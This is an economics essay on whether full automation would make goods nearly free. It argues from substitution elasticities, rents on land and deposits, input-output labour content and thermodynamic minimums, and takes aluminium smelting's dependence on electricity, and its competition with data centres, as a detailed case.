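# Energy, raw materials and land as limits on automated production

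## What a good still costs when labour is free

Making any physical good takes labour, machines, energy, materials and land, which economists call inputs. Artificial intelligence and robots could in principle take over all the work that people now do in production, an assumption called full automation. Wages would then drop out of the cost of goods, but the cost of energy, materials and land would remain. Prices would depend largely on how far producers could use less of those inputs or do without them. Economists treat this as a question of substitution, and John Hicks introduced a measure of it in a 1932 study of wages.

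### The claim that goods will be nearly free

Several prominent people in technology expect automation to bring prices close to zero. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in a podcast interview that AI and robots would make everything "free, basically" (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said prices would be "very, very low" when "all labor is free" (Shontell, 2026, *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*). In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that money would stop mattering by 2036. Khosla replied that this would hold "only if the politics permits" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Lichtenberg also points out that both men have large financial stakes in the technology. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) lists "Growth is infinite" as a guiding principle, on the grounds that better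 technology can remedy shortages of resources.

The same people concede physical limits, usually in passing. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk predicted that money would lose its relevance but added, "There will still be constraints on power, electricity and mass" (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). Two months later in Davos, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, he imagined AI that is "essentially free or close to it" but named electrical power as the limiting factor in deploying it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically, but he also writes in *Three Observations* (2025) that the price of luxury goods and of "a few inherently limited resources like land may rise even more dramatically". Peter Diamandis, who interviewed Musk on the January podcast, was perhaps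 the most careful, saying that things get down to the "basic cost of materials, electricity".

Some of what Musk says concerns money and has little bearing on cost. He explained on the podcast that dollar prices are the ratio between the output of goods and the money supply, so prices fall when output grows faster than the money supply. That describes the general price level, which a central bank could hold up by creating more money. The cost that matters here is what people must give up to have a good, such as the electricity, copper or floor space that could have gone into something else. Musk seems to accept this when he predicts that the future currency "will essentially just be wattage". If people paid in energy, a good that took ten kilowatt-hours to make would still cost ten times as much as a good that took one.

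He has another argument that does not require costs to fall to zero. He says robots would make so much that they would "saturate all human desire", and a good that everyone already has enough of has no price, like air. This could well happen with socks or routine legal advice. It is much less plausible for houses in the centre of Paris, because their supply is limited. Altman's exception for land and luxury goods covers roughly this kind of good.

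### What remains in a price without wages

Khosla puts labour at $15 trillion of United States output, about half of the total. If labour's cost share (its share of a product's total cost) is 50% and every other payment stays the same, free labour cuts prices roughly in half. Khosla expects a larger fall. He suspects that by 2040, $30,000 or even $10,000 will buy much more than $100,000 does today, which would require prices to fall by over 70% for the first figure and over 90% for the second. The rest of the fall has to come from cuts in payments other than wages.

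If labour were free, some of a producer's other costs would fall too. Part of the price of a shirt covers wear on the loom, and a loom built by robots would cost less to replace. The same is true of the trucks, the warehouse and the power station. Full automation could therefore save a company more than its own payroll, because its suppliers' bills also include wages, as do the bills those suppliers pay. But robots use power and wear out, so "free" labour would still cost the energy, materials and upkeep they need. Cheaper machinery also wouldn't remove payments to the owners of things nobody manufactures, such as land and mineral deposits.

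Suppose a tonne of wheat costs $100 in labour, machines and fuel on good land and $160 on poor land, and buyers want more wheat than the good land can yield. The price then has to cover the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, which is $160 on the poor land. The owner of the good land also collects $160 and keeps $60 as rent, which is income from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. If automation halves the cost of farming everywhere, the price falls to $80 and the rent to $30, and consumers get the benefit.

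Now suppose that all the land is equally good and already under wheat, that yields cannot rise, and that no wheat can come in from outside. Land is then a fixed input, meaning that nobody can produce more of it. Automation might cut the cost of farming to $10 a tonne, but the supply of wheat stays the same, so buyers still pay $160 a tonne. The landowner's rent rises to $150 a tonne and absorbs the entire saving. Real cases fall between these two, and which one they resemble depends on whether producers can get more output from the same land or find a substitute for it.

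### Cheap, replaceable, unlimited

An input can be cheap, replaceable or abundant without having the other two properties. People who write about abundance often overlook this, and assume that an input won't limit production because it is cheap or because the Earth holds a lot of it.

Water costs many farmers very little, but no crop grows without it, and a river basin holds a limited amount. Silver is expensive and finite, and photographers once depended on it because film contains silver salts. Digital cameras ended most of that demand by replacing film. The rare-earth metals in electronic and industrial equipment are abundant but expensive to extract. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of what economic models imply about AI and growth, note that these metals occur throughout the Earth's crust in low concentrations, so they should not hold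 back growth permanently as long as there is energy to mine and refine them.

Sunlight comes closest to an unlimited input. By Trammell and Korinek's figure, it delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity consumes it. Musk said at Davos that a square of solar panels 160 kilometres on a side could power the whole United States. This looks somewhat optimistic. He puts average American electricity use at about 500 gigawatts, so each square metre of the site would have to average about 20 watts, and existing American solar farms average about 12. A square 200 kilometres on a side would be more realistic, and would still cover only about half a percent of the country's land. The land is therefore probably sufficient, but the electricity still costs money because someone has to make the panels, batteries and cables, which contain silicon, copper and aluminium.

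Trammell and Korinek observe that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this share is not appreciably rising. That is good evidence that resources are cheap at the economy's present scale, but little evidence that they would stay cheap if demand grew a hundredfold. That would depend on how replaceable they are.

### How easily one input can replace another

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose a bakery can make its pastry with butter or margarine. If butter becomes 10% more expensive relative to margarine and the bakery cuts its ratio of butter to margarine by 20%, σ is about 2. The bakery then spends about 12% less on butter, relative to margarine, even though butter costs more.

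If butter becomes 10% more expensive relative to flour, a baker can make the dough a little leaner, but the ratio of butter to flour might fall by only 5%. That gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.5, and spending on butter rises relative to spending on flour. At σ = 1, the fall in relative quantity just offsets the rise in relative price, so each input keeps its share of spending. At σ = 0, the ratio of inputs is fixed. A bicycle, for example, needs two wheels and one frame whatever wheels cost.

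Economists often describe a whole economy with a formula that builds in a single value of σ:

Y = [aR^r + (1 − a)X^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output. R is a physical input in fixed supply, such as land or an ore. X is everything that automation can multiply, which under full automation includes machines, software and the robots that have replaced workers. The weight a is the share of income that goes to the owners of R at the start, when R and X both equal 1. At σ = 1 the exponent r is zero and the formula is undefined, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, Y = R^a × X^(1 − a).

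### A worked example

If the resource starts with a tenth of all income (a = 0.1) and R stays at 1 while automation multiplies X, the results vary greatly with σ.

| X | Output at σ = 0.5 | Resource's share | Output at σ = 1 | Resource's share | Output at σ = 2 | Resource's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 7.9 | 10% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 63 | 10% | 83 | 1.1% |
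| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | 501 | 10% | 816 | 0.35% |

Income shares follow from relative prices. In a competitive market, the price of the resource R relative to X rises with the ratio X/R raised to the power 1/σ. If X grows a hundredfold and R stays fixed, this relative price rises 10,000-fold at σ = 0.5, 100-fold at σ = 1, and 10-fold at σ = 2. Because there are also 100 times as many units of X to pay, the resource's income relative to that of X rises 100-fold at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1, and falls to a tenth at σ = 2.

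At σ = 0.5 output can never exceed 10, however many robots there are. The exponent r is then −1, so the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.1/R + 0.9/X). As X grows, 0.9/X approaches zero, and with R = 1 output approaches 1/0.1. Each unit of output needs at least a tenth of a unit of the resource, and only one unit is available. When the number of machines rises a hundredfold, the price of a unit of X, measured in output, falls by more than 99%, and the total income of machine owners falls from 0.9 to 0.76. So robot labour can be nearly free while the goods it produces remain scarce, and the gains go to whoever owns the resource.

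The column for σ = 2 looks like the world that Musk and Khosla describe, with output up 83-fold and the resource down to about 1% of income. The resource's owners still become about nine times richer, because their income rises from 10% of an output of 1 to 1.1% of an output of 83. Altman's prediction that land will become more expensive as other things get cheaper therefore does not depend on land being hard to replace. A fixed input gains value in all three cases, and σ determines whether its owners receive a small share of the added output or most of it.

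Trammell and Korinek state the general result for the hard case: a fixed input that machines and labour cannot easily replace eventually limits output, and its share of income rises towards one. They think such a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. They also think it optimistic to suppose that resources will place no drag on growth at all, and so they do their own calculations at σ = 1. That seems a reasonable middle course, though it is a choice and not a measurement. The steady resource share is what one would expect at σ = 1. It is also what one would expect at a lower σ if miners and drillers had kept expanding supply along with the economy, which they largely have. (Growth theorists have worked on a harsher version of the problem since the 1970s, in which the resource runs down as people use it.)

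The formula simplifies in other ways too. It uses a single σ, but each process has its own, and buyers can substitute further by switching to products that need less of the scarce input. It is also not always obvious whether an input belongs in R or X. Electricity looks like a fixed input for a factory whose grid connection is full, but over some years robots could build more power stations, and electricity would then belong mostly in X.

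### Why a month is harder than a decade

The value of σ also depends on how long producers have to adjust. If the price of gas doubles, a household with a gas boiler can do little in the first month except turn down the thermostat. Within a year or two it can insulate the roof. When the boiler wears out, the household can replace it with a heat pump and stop using gas. Factories also adjust slowly, because engineers choose the proportions of fuel, material and machinery when they design a plant, and those proportions are mostly fixed once it is built. Managers can idle the least efficient line and buy in some intermediate products. To go further, they need new equipment, new suppliers, and often new permits and safety tests.

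The formula shows how much even a little flexibility reduces the loss of output in a shortage. If R = X = 1 and a = 0.1, as before, and 30% of the resource then disappears, output falls by the full 30% when σ is zero. At σ = 0.1, a plausible order of magnitude for the first weeks, output falls by about 13%, and the price of the resource relative to everything else rises roughly 35-fold. At σ = 0.5, after some years of adjustment, the loss of output is about 4% and the relative price has only doubled. Most of the damage from a sudden shortage therefore comes before producers have had time to adjust.

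This both supports and weakens the claim that automated goods will be nearly free. Tesla's argument that innovation remedies shortages has some force in the long run, because inventors can raise σ. Automated engineers and construction crews might also shorten a decade of adjustment to a few years. But an economy that multiplied its machines very quickly would have to adjust unusually fast, and it might run into short-run scarcities that a slower one would have avoided.

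### The least energy a process can use

Inventors can raise σ only so far where energy is concerned, because the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of energy, called the thermodynamic minimum, for any given transformation of matter. Lifting a tonne by 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kilowatt-hours with any crane. Removing fresh water from seawater also has a minimum, because salt water draws fresh water through a membrane with a pressure of about 27 atmospheres. Pushing one cubic metre of fresh water out against that pressure takes about 0.75 kilowatt-hours. As fresh water leaves, the remaining brine becomes saltier and the pressure rises, so a plant that recovers half of its intake needs at least about 1 kilowatt-hour per cubic metre. Good modern plants use around 3. Better membranes and pumps could save at most about two-thirds of that, whoever or whatever designs the plant, so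 with a fixed supply of energy such plants could produce at most about three times as much water as today. No real plant would reach even that, because the minimum applies to an infinitely slow process, and running faster takes more energy.

The Cobb–Douglas form (σ = 1), and any σ above 1, must eventually fail as a description of a single physical process that needs a minimum amount of energy. At σ = 1, enough machines can push the energy per unit of output as close to zero as one likes, which is physically impossible for desalting water or splitting an ore. At σ = 0.5 the formula includes a minimum, which is a tenth of a unit in the example above. For many other activities the minimum is so low that it hardly matters. Moving a crate across level ground has no minimum in principle, since a perfect machine would recover at the end the energy it used at the start. The minimum also applies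 to a process, not a product, so a city that catches rain or cleans its waste water needs far less energy, or none, for separating salt. Because the minimum is in kilowatt-hours, the money cost of a cubic metre of desalted water can keep falling as long as energy gets cheaper.

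## How industries differ in labour, energy and material costs

If labour were free, prices would fall most in industries where labour makes up most of the cost, and labour's share varies about fivefold between industries. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publish the figures. Both divide the value of an industry's output into pay; purchases of energy, materials and services; and a remainder that goes mainly to the owners of capital.

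DBnomics' *Shares of Gross Output by Industry* republishes the BEA figures for farming, which run to 2025. BLS's *Primary Metal Products* (2025) and BLS's *Nonmetallic Mineral Products* (2025) give the latest figures, for 2024, for basic metals and for mineral products such as cement, concrete and glass. The rows marked "about" are rough, unofficial estimates of recent American proportions, but they are good enough to rank the industries.

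| Industry | Labour | Energy | Materials | Services, capital and taxes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer services, including custom software | about 60% | under 1% | about 5% | about 35% | estimate |
| Health care | about 50% | about 1% | about 10% | about 40% | estimate |
| Restaurants | about 35% | about 2% | about 25% | about 40% | estimate |
| Construction | about 35% | about 2% | about 30% | about 35% | estimate |
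| Cement, glass and other mineral products | 25.8% | 4.3% | 30.9% | 39.0% | BLS, 2024 |
| Basic metals | 18.2% | 3.2% | 53.1% | 25.5% | BLS, 2024 |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 12.1% | 2.3% | 45.6% | 40.0% | DBnomics, 2025 |
| Car making | about 10% | about 1% | about 65% | about 25% | estimate |

The construction estimate starts from BEA's *Compensation of employees* (2025), which puts pay in the industry at $799 billion in 2024, on output of somewhat over $2 trillion. For farming, the last cost column consists of 12.8% purchased services and 29.3% operating surplus, which is what remains after pay, purchases and taxes. Taxes come to minus 2% because farmers receive more in subsidies than they pay in taxes on production.

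Farming probably uses more labour than the table suggests. BEA's pay figure covers employees only, so farm owners' own work is counted in the surplus. An older BEA table, *Input Components by Industry*, shows how much farms differ. In 1992 livestock producers spent 83% of their revenue on purchases, such as feed, and 5% on pay. For crops and other farm products the figures were 47% and 7%, and 43% was left for land, machinery and the farmer.

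BLS and BEA figures are not strictly comparable, because output in BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) excludes sales between establishments in the same industry. If a steel mill sells to a foundry, BLS leaves out both the sale and the purchase, so the labour share of basic metals is higher than in BEA's accounts.

Cost shares also move with prices. According to BLS's *Labor Share for Manufacturing* (2024), labour's share in iron and steel mills fell from 12.9% in 2020 to 8.0% in 2021. This was because steel prices rose sharply, not because of automation, and the same payroll became a smaller part of a much larger revenue.

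Energy is a surprisingly small share of costs in industries that run furnaces and kilns, though that does not make it easy to replace. In basic metals, BLS put the share at 3.2% in 2024, down from 13.9% in 1987 and 14.7% in 2001. Cheap shale gas, more melting of scrap and the closure of many American aluminium smelters probably explain much of the fall.

### The labour inside purchased goods

A car maker spends only about a tenth of its revenue on its own workers, but it buys seats, glass and steel from companies that have workers too. Economists trace this labour with an input-output table, a statistical table of what each industry buys from every other industry. (The same tables can be used to work out how fast an economy could grow.) The price equation is

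p = A′p + v

Here p is the list of prices, one for each industry's product. A is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the amount of product i that industry j uses up to make one unit of its own product. A′ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so each row shows one industry's purchases. A′p is what each industry pays its suppliers per unit of output. The last term, v, is value added per unit, which covers wages, payments to the owners of capital and land, and taxes.

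In a hypothetical economy with two stages, a parts maker buys nothing from other companies. For every $100 of parts, it pays $40 in wages and $60 to the owners of its machines and site. For every $100 of cars, a car maker spends $75 on parts and $10 on wages, which leaves $15 for its owners and taxes.

For every $100 of a car's price, the car maker pays $10 to its own workers, a direct labour share of 10%, and spends $75 on parts. The parts maker pays 40% of that $75, or $30, to its workers, so the total labour share is 40%. If labour becomes free and all other payments stay the same, the parts bill falls to $45. Adding the car maker's other $15 of payments brings the car's price to $60. This 40% fall is four times the fall from removing only the car maker's own labour costs.

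Real supply chains have no first stage, because steel mills use trucks and truck makers use steel. The equation handles this by solving for all prices at once:

p = (I − A′)⁻¹v = v + A′v + A′A′v + …

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The first term on the right is the industry's own value added, the second is its suppliers' value added, the third is their suppliers' value added, and so on. Each term is smaller than the one before, so the sum is finite. Replacing v with wages alone gives the total labour content of every product.

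If one ignores foreign trade, total labour content averaged over everything that households, governments and investors buy equals labour's share of value added. This is because sales between companies cancel out, and what remains is somebody's income. BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025) puts that share between 66% and 69% in every year from 1987 to 2000, and it has fallen somewhat since. Khosla's figure of half is lower partly because he compares pay with all national output, which includes the rental value of housing.

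Industries' labour shares are much more alike when they include the labour behind each industry's purchases. Suppose labour makes up half the value of everything companies buy. Farming spends 12% of its revenue on its own labour and about 61% on purchases, so its total labour share would be about 42%. A computer-services company that spends 60% on pay and 30% on purchases would have a total share of 75%. That is less than twice farming's share, compared with five times when only direct labour is counted.

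Even the total share leaves out the labour used to make machines. A covers only goods that an industry uses up within the year. Machines last longer, so their cost appears in v, as payments to the owners of capital. If $20 of the $60 car price goes to replace worn-out machines, and 40% of a machine's price is labour, free labour would save another $8.

An AI engineer's essay, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, argues that the cost of machines can be traced back to labour, energy and natural resources. It uses the example of MRI scanners, which often cost over $1 million. The superconducting magnet requires complex equipment that manufacturers build in small numbers, so the price of each scanner includes a lot of skilled work. This is plausible, but the cost breakdown came from OpenAI's o3, an AI model whose precise figures the engineer does not trust.

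### What remains at the end of the chain

A solar farm buys no fuel, so nearly all of its costs are panels, cables, installation, upkeep, land and finance. Automation could make most of these cheaper, which would also lower the price of the electricity.

Tracing each cost back in this way eventually leads to things that nobody can produce, such as mineral deposits, land, sunlight and time. Sunlight is free, but the land it falls on has an owner. Time is priced through interest, because whoever pays for a solar farm today waits years to get the money back and could have used it for something else in the meantime.

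A solar installation that costs $1,000, lasts 25 years and is financed at 7% interest must earn about $86 a year to cover the loan. On average, $40 of that repays the principal and $46 is interest. If automation cuts the cost of building it to $200, the yearly cost falls to about $17, and the interest falls in proportion.

That assumes the interest rate stays at 7%. If investors could earn 30% a year by buying robots, they would not lend to a solar farm for less. The $200 installation would then have to earn about $60 a year, and an 80% fall in building costs would cut the yearly cost by only 30%. A boom in automation could therefore delay part of the fall in prices, especially for long-lived goods such as power stations and houses.

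Payments for deposits are harder to isolate. American mining, including oil and gas, averaged $578 billion a year in output and $311 billion in value added in recent years, according to DBnomics' *Composition of Gross Output by Industry*. Of that value added, $77 billion (13% of output) went to workers' pay and $46 billion to taxes less subsidies. That leaves about $188 billion, a third of output, for the owners of rigs, mines and deposits. Part of this pays for rigs, which automation could make cheaper. The rest is rent on good deposits, but the accounts do not show how large that rent is.

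Taxes can keep a price up however little the good costs to make, and in American mining they already take about 8% of output. Market power has a similar effect. Suppose a company is the only seller of a drug that nobody would buy at $100, and each dollar off the price brings in the same number of extra buyers. If a dose costs $40 to make, the most profitable price is $70, halfway between the two. If automation cuts the production cost to zero, the most profitable price is still $50. Software companies have been in roughly this position for decades, since an extra copy costs them almost nothing to make and many still charge a good deal for it. Competition could remove this markup, but patents and networks of existing users often prevent that.

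### How easily industries replace energy

The price equation holds A fixed, which assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero. Economists have tried for decades to measure how much companies change their mix of inputs when energy becomes more expensive, and their estimates vary widely.

Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier estimates), distinguishes the Morishima elasticity from the cross-price elasticity. Suppose energy prices rise by 10%, and a factory uses 4% less energy and 1% more machinery. The ratio of machinery to energy has risen by about 5%, so the Morishima elasticity, which is close to σ as defined earlier, is about 0.5. The cross-price elasticity counts only the 1% increase in machinery, so it is 0.1. A reader who mistakes the cross-price elasticity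 for the Morishima elasticity could conclude that substitution is five times harder than it is.

Estimates also depend on the kind of data used. In the meta-analysis, the average Morishima elasticity between capital and energy when the price of energy changes is about 0.22 in time series and 0.59 in panel data. Time series follow one industry or country from year to year, and mostly capture what companies do with the equipment they have. Panels also compare countries or industries, and differences in energy prices between them often last long enough for companies to build different plants. The gap therefore seems to reflect how long companies had to adjust, though it may also reflect other differences between the countries or industries compared.

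For single industries, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and a combination of capital and labour lie between about 0.2 and 0.7. It is less clear which industries can substitute more easily than others. Estimates for 71 sectors cluster around similar values, with no general difference between manufacturing and services. Other work, using a common method and database, finds differences between industries large enough to make any single assumed value misleading. A ranking of industries by σ would probably change with the method used.

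Replacing one kind of energy with another seems to be much easier than replacing energy with other inputs. Data from up to 26 countries for 1995–2009 give an elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy of around 2 in electricity generation and close to 3 in other industries. The grids in these countries still had plenty of fossil-fuel plants to back up wind and solar power on calm days and at night, so the figures may be too optimistic for a grid without such plants.

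Estimates of substitution also depend on how a model treats technical progress. If furnaces improve during years when energy happens to be expensive, a model with no separate trend for technology will count the improvement as substitution. Changes in the mix of products cause a similar error. When energy prices rise, a country may close its most energy-intensive plants and import their products. Energy use per dollar of output then falls, even though no plant uses less energy to make the same product. Industry-level estimates are therefore likely to overstate how easily a single process can replace energy with other inputs.

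When σ is below 1, energy takes a growing share of costs as automation makes everything else cheaper. Energy now makes up 3.2% of costs in basic metals. If it became ten times as expensive relative to the industry's other inputs, its share would rise to about 9% at σ = 0.5 and about 17% at σ = 0.2. Neither share comes close to stopping production. But even though energy's share is low today, it could become one of the larger costs of making a metal if most of the other costs disappeared.

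### Where prices would fall most and least

On these figures, full automation would cut prices most in computer services and health care, which spend heavily on labour and little on scarce resources. Construction should also become much cheaper, apart from the cost of land. Restaurants would save on cooks, waiters and the labour used to produce their ingredients, but those on busy streets would still pay rent. Prices would fall least in farming and mining, where land and deposits limit supply, and for metals and other materials that depend on those industries. Car prices would probably fall more than one would expect from the tiny share of direct labour in their cost.

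There is a little evidence that AI is already having this effect. BEA (2026) reports research that links heavier use of AI in an industry to faster productivity growth, labour savings and lower prices. From 2021 to 2024, productivity grew faster in nine of the 11 industries that used AI most than in the economy as a whole, though BEA does not claim that AI was the cause.

A large labour share means that automation could save a lot of money, but it is little guide to how hard those savings will be to achieve. Construction has a large labour share, but its measured productivity has been a significant drag on American growth since 1997. Economists have not settled whether the cause is faulty measurement, regulation or a real decline in building methods. In health care, patients may keep paying for human company even when a machine could do the work.

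Setting wages to zero in the price equation gives only a first estimate. It overstates the saving because it leaves out the cost of the robots, and understates it because it leaves out how companies would redesign their products around inputs that had become cheap. Holding payments to landowners and mine owners constant may be the most serious simplification, because rising rents could offset part of the saving. The equation counts pollution only if someone has to pay for it.

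Industry averages also hide the processes that depend most on one input. Lime and gypsum plants, which heat rock in kilns much as cement plants do, had a labour share of 13.9% in 2022 according to BLS's *Labor Share for Manufacturing* (2025), compared with 23.6% for mineral products as a whole. The 3.2% energy share of basic metals is likewise an average across foundries, rolling mills and aluminium smelters, and electricity is one of the smelters' largest costs.

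## Aluminium smelting and the electricity it cannot do without

Aluminium is the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, but it occurs almost only in compounds with oxygen. Smelters separate the two with an electric current. Electricity makes up roughly 40% of their costs, according to *Strategic Loads* (Seo, 2026), which summarises a report by SAFE, an American think tank that campaigns for domestic aluminium production. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Requirements for Aluminum Production* (2007) put the share at about a third. Full automation would cut this cost only if it made electricity cheaper, because labour, whether human or robotic, cannot replace the current.

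### From powder to metal

Refineries first turn bauxite ore into alumina (Al₂O₃). Merrill (2026), in the US Geological Survey's annual summary *Aluminum*, estimates world bauxite resources at 55 to 75 billion tonnes, enough to meet demand well into the future.

Alumina melts only above 2,000°C, so smelters dissolve it in cryolite, a fluoride salt that is liquid at about 960°C. The process takes place in a cell, a steel box around ten metres long with a carbon lining. Blocks of carbon, called anodes, hang into the liquid from above. Direct current flows from the anodes through four or five centimetres of molten salt to a pool of aluminium on the floor of the cell. At the surface of the pool, dissolved aluminium gains electrons and becomes metal. At the anodes, oxygen loses electrons and combines with the carbon:

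2Al₂O₃ + 3C → 4Al + 3CO₂

Workers siphon off the metal. The reaction consumes the anodes, so workers replace them about every four weeks. A tonne of aluminium takes 1.94 tonnes of alumina and 0.43 tonnes of anode, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017).

Aluminium and oxygen release a great deal of energy when they combine, and separating them takes the same amount. Every process that starts from alumina therefore has the same theoretical energy requirement. A skilled operator can reduce waste but cannot lower that requirement. Workers could in principle supply the energy by turning generators by hand. A fit person can sustain about 100 watts, so generating the 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) that a smelter typically uses to make a tonne of aluminium would take one person about 75 years of eight-hour working days.

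### The minimum and the practice

Each aluminium atom needs three electrons, which fixes the charge at 2,980 ampere-hours per kilogram. Energy is charge times voltage, so the electricity needed for a tonne, in MWh, is

E = 2.98 × V / η

The U.S. Department of Energy's values for a modern smelting cell in 2007 were 4.6 volts, with 95% of the current producing metal. At those values, a cell uses 14.4 MWh of electricity per tonne of aluminium. The reaction itself needs only 1.2 volts at 960°C. The remaining voltage pushes the current through the salt, the carbon and the connectors, and that energy turns into heat.

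Some of the heat in a smelting cell is necessary, because the reaction absorbs heat and the metal leaves the cell hot. The thermodynamic minimum, including this heat, is 5.99 MWh per tonne with carbon anodes and 9.03 MWh without them. The carbon supplies the difference of about 3 MWh, so it already replaces some of the electricity. Engineers have long worked on inert anodes, which would not burn away or emit carbon dioxide. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre expects them to reduce the industry's power demand, but they raise the minimum by half, so saving power would require cells that waste much less heat than today's.

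| | First commercial cells | 1948 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per tonne | over 40 MWh | 18.5–19 MWh | 12.9–13.5 MWh |
| Labour in the cell hall per tonne | no figure | 5–8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Metal per cell per day | no figure | 385 kg | 2,475 kg |

Between 1948 and 1999 smelters cut labour per tonne by about three-quarters and electricity by about 30%. By 2007 the best cells used slightly less than 13 MWh per tonne, and the U.S. Department of Energy described energy use as falling by 0.2% to 0.5% a year. Even at 0.5% a year, the best cells would take about 150 years to reach the minimum. Seo gives a range of 13 to 16 MWh for smelters today. Some of the spread comes from differences in what companies include. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* distinguishes the direct current that enters the cells from a larger figure that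 also includes power for pollution control and losses in converting the current.

The remaining waste is hard to remove. No commercially available material both insulates well and withstands molten cryolite, so smelters let heat escape through the cell walls so that a crust of frozen salt forms and protects them. The current also creates magnetic forces that make waves in the pool of metal. If a wave touches an anode it causes a short circuit, so operators keep the anodes higher than they otherwise would, and the current loses more energy crossing the extra salt. Automated research might well solve both problems. The U.S. Department of Energy labels as "impractical" the energy savings between what tested technologies could achieve and the thermodynamic minimum, but accepts that further research could narrow that gap.

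Smelters can also save electricity by using more machinery. If they pass less current through each square centimetre of anode, they lose less energy per tonne, but they need more or larger cells for the same output. Robots that made cells cheaply would make this worthwhile more often. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between machinery and electricity is therefore above zero, but the scope for substitution is limited. With a fixed supply of electricity, cutting consumption from 13 MWh per tonne to the theoretical minimum would yield only 2.2 times as much metal.

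Iron is similar, since the best plants use about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires. Titanium producers use far more than the minimum, but attempts to replace their process have failed, so a large gap doesn't mean savings are easy. The reactions that extract copper from sulphide ores release more energy than they take in, and much of the energy producers use goes into crushing rock.

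### The electricity bill for a tonne

Aluminium traded at $2,838.50 a tonne in London on 1 December 2026, according to the Chinese market report *伦敦基本金属多数上涨，LME期锡涨1.84%* (每日经济新闻, 2026). The table compares that price with the cost of 15 MWh of electricity at three prices from Seo.

| Price per MWh | What the price represents | Electricity for one tonne | Share of metal price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | what a new US smelter needs | $600 | 21% |
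| $81 | average US industrial rate, 2024 | $1,215 | 43% |
| $115 | what data centres can sustain | $1,725 | 61% |

At $115, a smelter would have about $1,100 left for everything else. Alumina has mostly cost $300 to $500 a tonne in recent years, so the alumina for a tonne of metal would cost very roughly $600 to $1,000. The remainder probably would not cover anodes, wages, repairs and the plant itself.

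Labour costs much less than electricity. At an assumed $60 an hour, including benefits, the 1.7 hours of cell-hall work per tonne of metal cost about $100. Replacing all of these workers with free robots would save a smelter about as much as a $7 per MWh cut in its electricity price. Maintenance crews, anode makers and casting workers add to the wage bill, but even three times as many hours would cost only half as much as electricity at $40 per MWh. Automation could save more indirectly, by making alumina and power stations cheaper.

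American smelters get more than the London price because of import tariffs, which reached 50% for most countries in June 2025. Merrill estimates that the US price averaged 180 cents a pound in 2025, or nearly $4,000 a tonne, up 39% on the year before. Yet American output of new metal fell slightly, from 676,000 to 660,000 tonnes, and half the country's smelting capacity stood idle. This fits SAFE's argument that tariffs do not supply the electricity smelters need, though one year is a short test. According to Seo, restarting an idle line of cells takes months and building a smelter takes most of a decade.

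Investors also have to believe that high prices will last. According to SAFE's *Grid Power, Industrial Might* (2025), a smelter needs a power contract of 10 to 20 years at about $30 to $40 per MWh, but the metal price can change much faster. ПРАЙМ's *Биржевая цена на алюминий с начала ноября снизилась более чем на 8%* (2026) reported that it fell by more than 8% in November 2026.

### Losing power to other buyers

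Smelters lost electricity to other users long before the AI boom. In 2001, drought and a heat wave drove up power prices in the American Pacific Northwest. Smelters there had contracts for cheap power at fixed prices and could earn more by selling it back than by making metal. Most of the region's smelters shut down, removing about 43% of national smelting capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

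Data centres now compete for the same supply. Smelter sites attract their developers because heavy transmission lines and a substation are already in place. The smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, stopped production in 2022, and its owner cited high power costs. Century Aluminum sold the site in early 2026 for $200 million to TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that is turning it into a data centre, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026). TeraWulf then leased it to the AI company Anthropic for 20 years in a deal worth $19 billion, according to Skibell's *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (2026). ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) gives the capacity as up to 401 megawatts of computing equipment, with the first phase due in the second half of 2027.

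The data centre's rent averages $950 million a year. A smelter running on 401 megawatts all year would make about 234,000 tonnes of aluminium, worth roughly $665 million at the London price or $930 million at the 2025 American price. It would have to buy its alumina and electricity out of that revenue. The tenant presumably pays for chips and power on top of the rent, since computing earns far more per kilowatt-hour than smelting.

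Alcoa agreed in October 2026 to sell part of a closed smelter at Massena, New York, to a data-centre developer for up to $315 million. The planned data centre would draw up to 635 megawatts, enough to smelt about 370,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, more than half of current American output. That demand may be some way off, because the state governor's moratorium on data centres had frozen the project by September, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026).

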